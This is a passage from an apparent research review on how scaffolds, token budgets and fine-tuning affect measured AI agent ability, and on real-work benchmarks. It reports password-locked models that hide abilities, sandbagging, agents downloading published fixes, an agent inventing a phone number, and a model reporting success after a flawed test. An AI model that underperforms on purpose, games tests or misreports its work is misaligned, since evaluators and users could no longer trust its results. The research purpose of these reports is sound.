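For four of the five models, the best scaffold also changed from one set of tasks to another. A company's own scaffold was not reliably the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three sets, but Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them.

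Li and colleagues counted only one run of each task, so the smaller gaps in the table may be luck. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily disappear in a second run, but its 19-task deficit in PI is too large to be explained by luck. The results are therefore better evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the scaffold than that Claude is ahead in OpenHands.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. But this comparison favours their conclusion, because models chosen for being similar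 will have similar scores, and almost any other difference will look large next to those small gaps. *How good is your harness?* (2026) statistically separated the effects of the scaffold and the model on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and found that picking the best scaffold gained about as much as picking the best model.

### Evidence for small effects

METR usually tests models in two simple scaffolds of its own, and sceptics had suggested that commercial products would do much better. In February 2026 METR published a comparison using its time-horizon measure, the length of task that an agent completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then sees the result. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate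 them before carrying one out.

METR then resampled its results to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, although this difference was not statistically significant either. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case it had been running short, and the result barely changed.

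The comparison was slightly biased against the products, because METR used whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit each model better. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex. It doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but the effect could still be fairly large. The products are also designed for a user who is present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted, but nobody was there to reply.

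Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed, a comparison that most earlier studies lacked. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks from the benchmark. Liu and Han cut off internet access because, in early trials with it, DeepSeek and Qwen had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

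On the hard tasks, each scaffold scored highest with two of the models, and two scaffolds tied for first with the seventh model. The pass rates on the larger set follow, with two figures where Liu and Han ran the whole set twice.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 of the tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
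| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

The table allows twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model. In eight of them, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence. They could also rule out an average difference of more than 2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models, although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much standing text.

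On the hard set, switching scaffolds changed the result of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or from fail to pass, in a typical pair of runs. Running the same scaffold again also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

Two differences between scaffolds were larger than the bounds. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds, probably because it does not ask a model to continue when a response exceeds the length limit. This ended 34 of its runs, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit helped, but not by enough to confirm the cause. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs, but on the larger set the two were within 2 points of each other.

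Two other comparisons also found little benefit from fuller or specially matched scaffolds. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks to compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds with a neutral one that works with any company's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Both differences were well within the margin of error. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested agents on chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. It ran four models in Codex, OpenHands and PI. None of the twelve combinations completed more chains than the same model did in mini-SWE-agent, and five did significantly worse.

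### Why the studies disagree

An agent's score depends partly on chance, since the same agent may find a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A small test can't show whether a difference of that size comes from the software around the model or from luck.

Liu and Han's figures show how many tasks a test needs to compare scaffolds. With 45 tasks, two runs disagree on about six, and only those six can show which scaffold is better. If the scaffolds are equally good, each of the six is a coin toss. All six will favour the same scaffold about 3% of the time, which just meets the usual 5% standard for significance. At least five of the six will favour the same one about 22% of the time, so a five-to-one split doesn't meet it. Even a real difference of 13 points,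 or six tasks, shows up as significant only about half the time.

A test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two scaffolds. If the scaffolds again got different results on 13% of the tasks (58), a 5-point lead would mean that one did better on about 40 of them and the other on 18. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

By this standard, many published differences are too small to interpret. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found differences of up to 8 points, or only four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's two scores on the Princeton leaderboard differ by 17 tasks out of 50, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

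The computer that runs the test adds more variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the model and scaffold fixed and changed only the computing resources available to the agent. The agent scored 6 points higher on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with unlimited resources than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Above that, it let the agent use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises readers to distrust score gaps of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

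A scaffold may score badly because it is poorly connected to the test or the model. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Epoch AI describes similar trouble between scaffolds and the companies that host models in a newsletter post on benchmarking. Some hosts cut responses short or returned errors, which a test may count as wrong answers. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. These losses affect anyone using such a set-up, but they don't show that one scaffold is better designed than another.

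Most of the largest performance gaps involve a general research scaffold or one with an obvious flaw, such as letting commands run forever. Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that programmers already use for this kind of work. Developers have presumably fixed the worst faults in such products, so switching between them helps less. A company that builds its own agent from scratch is more likely to see a large difference.

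A scaffold can help one model and hurt another, and an average over several models can hide both effects. On Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the completion rate of GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6's rate was 7 points lower, a difference that may have been chance. OpenAI designed Codex for its own models. Training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

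The effect may also vary with the type of task. In Arjmandi's test, Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse than the neutral one on repairs to companies' software and 24 points better on programming-contest problems. But Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems.

**Cost.** Two scaffolds may have the same pass rate but very different costs. Vats and Golev found small differences in score but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not perform detectably better.

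An agent's token use depends on how much fixed text the scaffold sends with every turn, how much of the record of earlier turns it keeps, and how many turns the model takes. A scaffold that sends little fixed text can therefore still use more tokens than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 turns in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold with the least fixed text, and 104 in Claude Code. Because the record grew with each turn, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

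Scaffolds that cost more to run don't reliably get better results either. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra passed 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 a task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. A company that finds a cheaper scaffold can lower its price or let the model work longer, which can narrow the product gap even if the best possible score doesn't change.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

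Models are taking over some of the work that scaffolds used to do. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which earlier agents relied on instructions and software to do. In one small example, GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, which doesn't set one, so it was less exposed to the fault that made Kimi K3 fail its image task.

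Minimal scaffolds also do very well on familiar work. On September 1, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) all ran in mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 5 first at 97%. Liu and Han tried removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, and using a version from a year earlier. None of these changes moved Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks by more than one task. Epoch AI's newsletter likewise reports larger scaffold effects on weaker models. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

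Scaffolding built for older models may even hinder newer ones. The Princeton team suggested that the detailed instructions in its CORE-Bench scaffold had helped weaker models but hindered Claude Opus 4.5. It also suggested that Anthropic might have tuned Opus 4.5 to work with Claude Code, and it could not tell from its data which explanation was right.

However, a model that already passes 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified can gain at most 3 points from a better scaffold, so the benchmark wouldn't show a larger benefit on harder work. On Terminal-Bench 4, where there was more room to improve, the right scaffold nearly doubled the score of Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models available. It passed 57% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30% in PI.

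Zhang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for scaffolds, because a model can respond to an error only if something reports the error to it. They point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than just removing them. They also cite an experiment in which automatic improvements to a scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench from 69.7% to 77.0%. Gundlach and colleagues think future models may build whatever tools they need, but they expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

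Both sides may be right about different parts of the scaffold. A strong model needs less help with planning a repair or editing a file, but it still can't reliably tell whether its finished work is correct. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten recent models to judge finished code, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Asking an agent to check again doesn't solve this. On most Terminal-Bench tasks, openJiuwen prompted Kimi K3 to recheck every requirement before finishing, but the reminder did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs Li and colleagues examined. The model often repeated the same flawed test and reported success.

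Information from outside the model helps more. Cuadron and Gupta had the scaffold notify the agent when its work had failed a hidden test, without giving the reason, and allow one attempt at a repair. The share of 20-request chains that agents completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, although the repairs sometimes broke other parts of the program. With two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, they also tried naming the failed tests, in a version of the experiment where the agent kept its memory of the work. This raised the share of mistakes repaired in one attempt from about 30% to about 47%.

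For a coding product that already has a strong model and a finished scaffold, another general redesign of the scaffold will probably add only a few points. Giving the agent a way to check its work, such as a test suite or an attentive customer, looks more valuable. This will be harder outside programming, because most offices have nothing like a test suite for a contract or a sales forecast.

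## Can anyone tell how much ability is still unused?

Nobody can measure all of a model's unused ability, because a test shows only what the model did in one set-up. If it passes 40% of the tasks, a better prompt or a higher token limit might raise that to 45% or to 90%. Testers can't try every prompt, tool and scaffold, so their results give only a lower bound on the model's ability. They can estimate part of the unused ability by comparing set-ups, and the differences range from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

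Even the lower bound holds only if the test is fair. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmark questions often leak into training data, and that developers can train models on very similar tasks. The score then overstates what the model can do on other tasks. The same model may also fail a task it could have done because a website's check for human users blocked it.

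Many published tests make little attempt to find a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. The median paper used models about 10 points below the best one available on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace. The gap was only 3.5 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, so the larger figure may be partly due to estimated dates. Also, only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change.

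### Raising the token limit until scores level off

The simplest way to look for unused ability is to let a model work longer until its score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each score was still rising at the highest limit they tried:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as flat if it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, all six models were flat by 16,000 tokens. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at 10 million. The rule is crude for small tests. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, with five attempts at each, one extra success adds 1.7 points, which is enough to make a flat curve count as rising.

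When a model's performance levels off, that doesn't prove it has reached its limit, because a different scaffold might improve it further. Two models levelled off on one of the UK institute's simulated network attacks, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

Other curves show no plateau. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests with limits of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit raised scores by about the same number of points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The extra ability was fairly cheap to find, since an average run at the highest limit cost around $10.

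Low token limits distort comparisons between models as well as their scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The higher limit also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

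### Trying harder on the same model

Testers can also leave the model unchanged and improve the prompt, tools and scaffold. Small details of a prompt can affect how well a model answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

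In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 33% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way. The best public scaffold known to use the same model completed 62.2%, so the simple scaffold missed at least 29 percentage points of the model's ability on this benchmark.

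They then forecast scores for both levels of effort. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating in a public vote on chatbot answers from its release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. The low forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, and the high one added the best published results. For January 2026, they predicted 54% and 87%. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, averaged 80.8% over 25 trials, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. That is much closer to the high forecast, though Anthropic's set-up didn't exactly match the set-ups behind either forecast.

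On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the two forecasts were only 11 percentage points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was because few people had yet worked on raising Cybench scores. If so, a small measured gap can mean that few people have tried to find the unused ability.

Getting the best possible effort from an agent on every task would be too expensive for most benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues propose studying a few expensive runs closely instead, with people stepping in when something irrelevant blocks the agent. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were. It also made up a phone number for the review form. The run cost about $1,000. Development cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.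 A single success shows that the task is possible, but not how often an agent would manage it. Strictly, such a run raises the lower bound on what agents can do rather than finding an upper bound, which is how Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim, since a later run could always do better.

### Recovering a deliberately hidden ability

Testers can't use any of these methods to find out how much ability they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, so the score with the password showed how much ability was hidden. They then fine-tuned the models, giving them a short round of further training, and measured how much of that ability came back without the password.

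On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject usually restored ability in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it but often remained far below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers. It recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on competition mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating a very weak model, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. This is worrying for the most capable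 models, because people may be unable to demonstrate the tasks that matter most.

Abilities that are hidden by accident may be harder to find. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model could also underperform on purpose, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that the abilities of such a model may be harder to elicit than those of a password-locked one.

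Another drawback of measuring ability by fine-tuning is that it can teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts training as elicitation only if it makes the model more reliable at producing behaviour it could already produce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the score before training can't show whether an ability is latent or missing, because the two may look identical. The amount of training needed is a better guide, since one demonstration can't teach a model to program.

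### Substitutes or complements?

Estimates of unused ability also depend on how the gains from unhobbling and from larger models combine. Aschenbrenner treated the two as substitutes. In his account, a company can improve its AI by training a bigger base model or by unhobbling the one it has, and if it does both, the gains add up.

The base model and the methods that bring out its abilities could instead be complements, so that each is worth little without the other. In the extreme case, useful ability is the smaller of two numbers, one for the model and one for the methods. If both are 3 and a larger training run lifts the model to 4, useful ability stays at 3 until someone improves the methods. The new model looks disappointing, even though it has abilities its predecessor lacked. Better methods are also worth little without a capable model, so nobody would have spent much effort teaching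 GPT-2 to operate a computer, which it was too weak to use for anything useful.

If the two are substitutes, a new method should help old models about as much as new ones, and a larger model should look better immediately. If they are complements, new methods should help newer models more, and some larger models should disappoint at first.

The best-known episode fits both views. In late 2024, AI companies were reportedly getting diminishing returns from pre-training while investing heavily in reasoning and computer use. They may have been trying to find either a replacement for scale or the methods that their latest base models needed.

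DeepSeek-R1 offered some evidence that good training can substitute for size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics benchmarks, which *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* described as a sign of "a large parameter overhang". But the result doesn't show that a small model could have done this without a larger one to learn from.

Tests of older models suggest the opposite. When AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limits for models from November 2025 and earlier, the newer models gained more. Similarly, worked examples tripled PaLM 540B's score but did not improve PaLM 8B's.

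Research on reinforcement learning suggests that this is because a model can't learn from a correct solution it never produces. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small models on artificial tasks that combined several simple skills. Some models could perform every skill separately but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples of the combined skills was enough to make reinforcement learning effective. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many attempts in the worst case.

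*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that post-training cannot bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pre-training. That seems too strong if post-training includes new examples, since Qu's models needed only a few to get started.

The evidence from scaffolds is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds made more difference to weaker models, as one would expect if they substitute for ability a model lacks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) predicted the same pattern on GAIA, a test of web research, file reading and other assistant work, but did not find it. The choice among three scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, more than for either of the weaker Claude models, and changed GPT-5.5's score by 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures lowers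 it to 14. Reasoning was turned off in all runs, and the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two.

Some techniques substitute for a better model, while others complement one. A scaffold that plans a repair for the model is a substitute, because a better model could plan the repair itself. A budget of 50 million tokens is a complement, because a model that loses track after 1 million can't use the rest.

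### Can claims about unhobbling be wrong?

Critics of Aschenbrenner object that unhobbling, unlike compute, has no unit of measurement, so a believer can blame any failure on a hobble that nobody has found yet. The complements view makes this even easier, because any disappointing model might perform better with the right methods.

The objection is sound for unhobbling as a whole. Compute-equivalent gain measures the effect of one technique on one test, but nobody has a defensible way to add up the effects of different techniques. Any claim that unhobbling will deliver a given amount of progress by a given year is therefore a guess, even when it appears on a chart beside measured quantities.

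That objection is much weaker against claims about particular hobbles, which forecasters can name and test in advance. They can be proved wrong if they say which change will help which model on which task, and by how much. Aschenbrenner named three hobbles in June 2024, and developers had begun removing two of them by the end of that October. Starace set a stricter test by registering numerical and directional predictions before collecting any data. One correct prediction was that changing the scaffold would move at least one model's score by 10 points or more. Two others were wrong, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold and that writing a plan first would help with tasks that involved reading files.

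### Is a large overhang left?

People who doubt that anyone can tell argue that evaluators would have to be better at eliciting a model's abilities than everyone who will work on it over the next several years, which is unlikely. They can also point out that no test of GPT-4o in spring 2024 could have shown how much reasoning training would soon add, because the method wasn't yet available to testers.

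Sceptics reply that improving scaffolds has helped less than waiting for better models. METR put a lot of effort into improving its scaffolds on its own tasks, and by the sceptics' account it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. METR later compared its scaffolds with commercial ones and found no clear advantage for the commercial ones. The same pattern appears over a longer period on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% with the best scaffold Pimpale and colleagues could find, and less than two years later Claude Opus 5 reached 97% with a minimal one.

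This is good evidence against a large overhang in coding scaffolds. It is weaker evidence about post-training, because the next model usually comes with better post-training as well as any improvement to its base, so some of the gain from waiting came from unhobbling by the developer.

The newest models probably still have some unused ability. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. Chance may explain part of that, but a model that is stronger overall probably has the skills for many of the tasks on which it does worse. The token curves suggest more unused ability in long jobs where an agent can check its work, such as hacking and programming, than in medical questions. Nobody can estimate how much a training method that doesn't exist yet would add.

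### Why safety tests need a margin

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release also gets only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that outsiders with a better scaffold, more compute or different ideas can exceed the developer's result. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 20%, the same model would score below it in the first test and above it in the second.

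The developer therefore needs to act while the measured score is well below the danger line. Part of that margin covers abilities that today's testers have missed, and they can shrink this part by testing more thoroughly. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether raising a model's limit still lets it solve harder tasks. The rest of the margin covers methods that people will invent after the test. Past gains are an imperfect guide to how large this part should be, because a method that arrives with newer models may help an old one less.

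The margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, test it again when a new technique appears, and tighten its controls. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so its margin has to cover every later improvement. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends that developers do their elicitation testing before they release weights. It also recommends that they publish results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

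No formula gives the right margin. AISI found a sevenfold difference in task length from the token limit alone, so a cautious developer could justify a very wide margin. But restricting a model for fear of what others might get out of it also keeps ordinary customers from abilities they could have used safely.

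## How well does AI do real work, and what holds it back?

By November 2026, the best AI model could complete about 40% of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a client, up from 2.5% a year earlier. AI does best when the instructions are complete and it can check its own result. It does much worse when it has to work out what someone wants or decide which findings matter. Better products could remove some of these weaknesses, but models also seem unable to improve with practice or judge what is important, which employers count on people to do.

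### Tests built from real work

OpenAI's GDPval covers the widest range of jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as a report advising a police chief on new rifles. Experts then compared a model's output with a person's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the tasks took people seven hours on average and that by February GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons. OpenAI has since built an internal follow-up with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

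The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do on the platform Upwork, such as animating earbuds and designing an apartment's interior. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected the projects, which had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and experts judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives a top score of 16.1% for July, and *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% in November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%.

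Some of that rise may come from a better set-up. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By November agents had up to 24 hours, according to Welingelichte Kringen. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the organisers extended the time limit and installed more software, so better models probably account for most of the gain since then.

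*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) covers a single profession in more depth. Its 100 tasks, designed with 502 current and former investment bankers, are the kind that junior bankers do and took people five hours on average. One is to model a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The agent has to find the company's accounts, project its cash flows, work out how much debt it could carry and deliver a spreadsheet that a senior banker can audit. Most tasks have more than 100 marking criteria, weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half the criteria, and bankers rated none of its outputs as ready for a client. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so this result is probably out of date.

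The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept a model's changes. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and listed the faults that would make them reject a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution with any of these faults scores zero, even if it works.

One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. A user would see the same message either way, but if a maintainer later changed where warnings go, the message would split in two, so this was grounds for rejection.

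In June, Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 100 hardest tasks in Cognition's test, at 34.3%. Cognition replaced the test with FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* lists November scores of 45.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, at about $45 a task, and 44.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, at about $6 a task.

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks, mostly from his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this into a test of six models on five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. Outputs were marked by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the requirements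 on average.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, no higher than its predecessor. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

A score of 82% does not mean that AI can do 82% of the job. Hong and colleagues stress that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that a manager would send back every October output. On the other hand, Epoch AI removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will always show AI falling short, so the complete lack of passes is weaker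 evidence than it seems about how well AI can do Epoch AI's work as a whole.

### Whole projects that AI has completed

AI has completed some projects far larger than any task in these tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude rewrote the original code, about 535,000 lines, in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

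An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, login screen and disk drivers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Ethan Mollick asked the same model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, as he describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing this, but Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

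People chose which demonstrations to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. Still, a model couldn't port half a million lines of working code by luck. Any explanation of what holds AI back has to cover why a model can do that and still fail to design a clear graph for Epoch AI.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that a port comes with an unusually complete specification. Whenever the engineer or the model is unsure what the new program should do, they can check the old one. Ordinary programming tasks are less fully specified. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work for a software vendor, point out that SWE-bench tasks come from problems that someone had described clearly and fixed cleanly. Developers also ask agents to choose between designs or decide what a new component should do, but benchmarks rarely include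 such requests.

A port is also easy to check. The compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and a test written for the old program can show whether the new one behaves the same way. An agent can therefore make thousands of mistakes, find them within minutes and correct them before anyone looks. But no error message appears if the revenue figure on a banker's slide doesn't match the spreadsheet. Lau and colleagues name this sort of inconsistency between files as a main cause of failure.

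The tests also differ in the material they give the model. GDPval supplies everything relevant to a task and nothing else. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor, mixes the useful files with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. In February the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, although its tasks took people only two hours. The clutter does not account for the whole 44-point gap, because Mercor had also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and it marks answers against a list of facts, whereas GDPval compares them with a person's work.

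AI's measured performance also depends heavily on how strictly people grade the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed fixes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency between reviewers. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 changes that agents proposed to real projects, in which acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%.

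Legal work shows a similar drop. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit, but only 15% on Harvey LAB-AA, where a piece of legal work must meet every requirement and one invented citation means a zero. The two tests differ in their tasks as well as their grading. But a law firm can't send a client a partly correct document, so the stricter score is more useful for deciding whether to let the model work alone.

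Strict grading can also be unfair to AI. METR's agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human programmer usually gets a list of corrections and tries again. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index also use tasks with a single request and a single delivery. They expect high scores to mean that people delegate more of their tasks and spend more time planning and checking, but not that AI can take over whole professions.

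### Learning on the job

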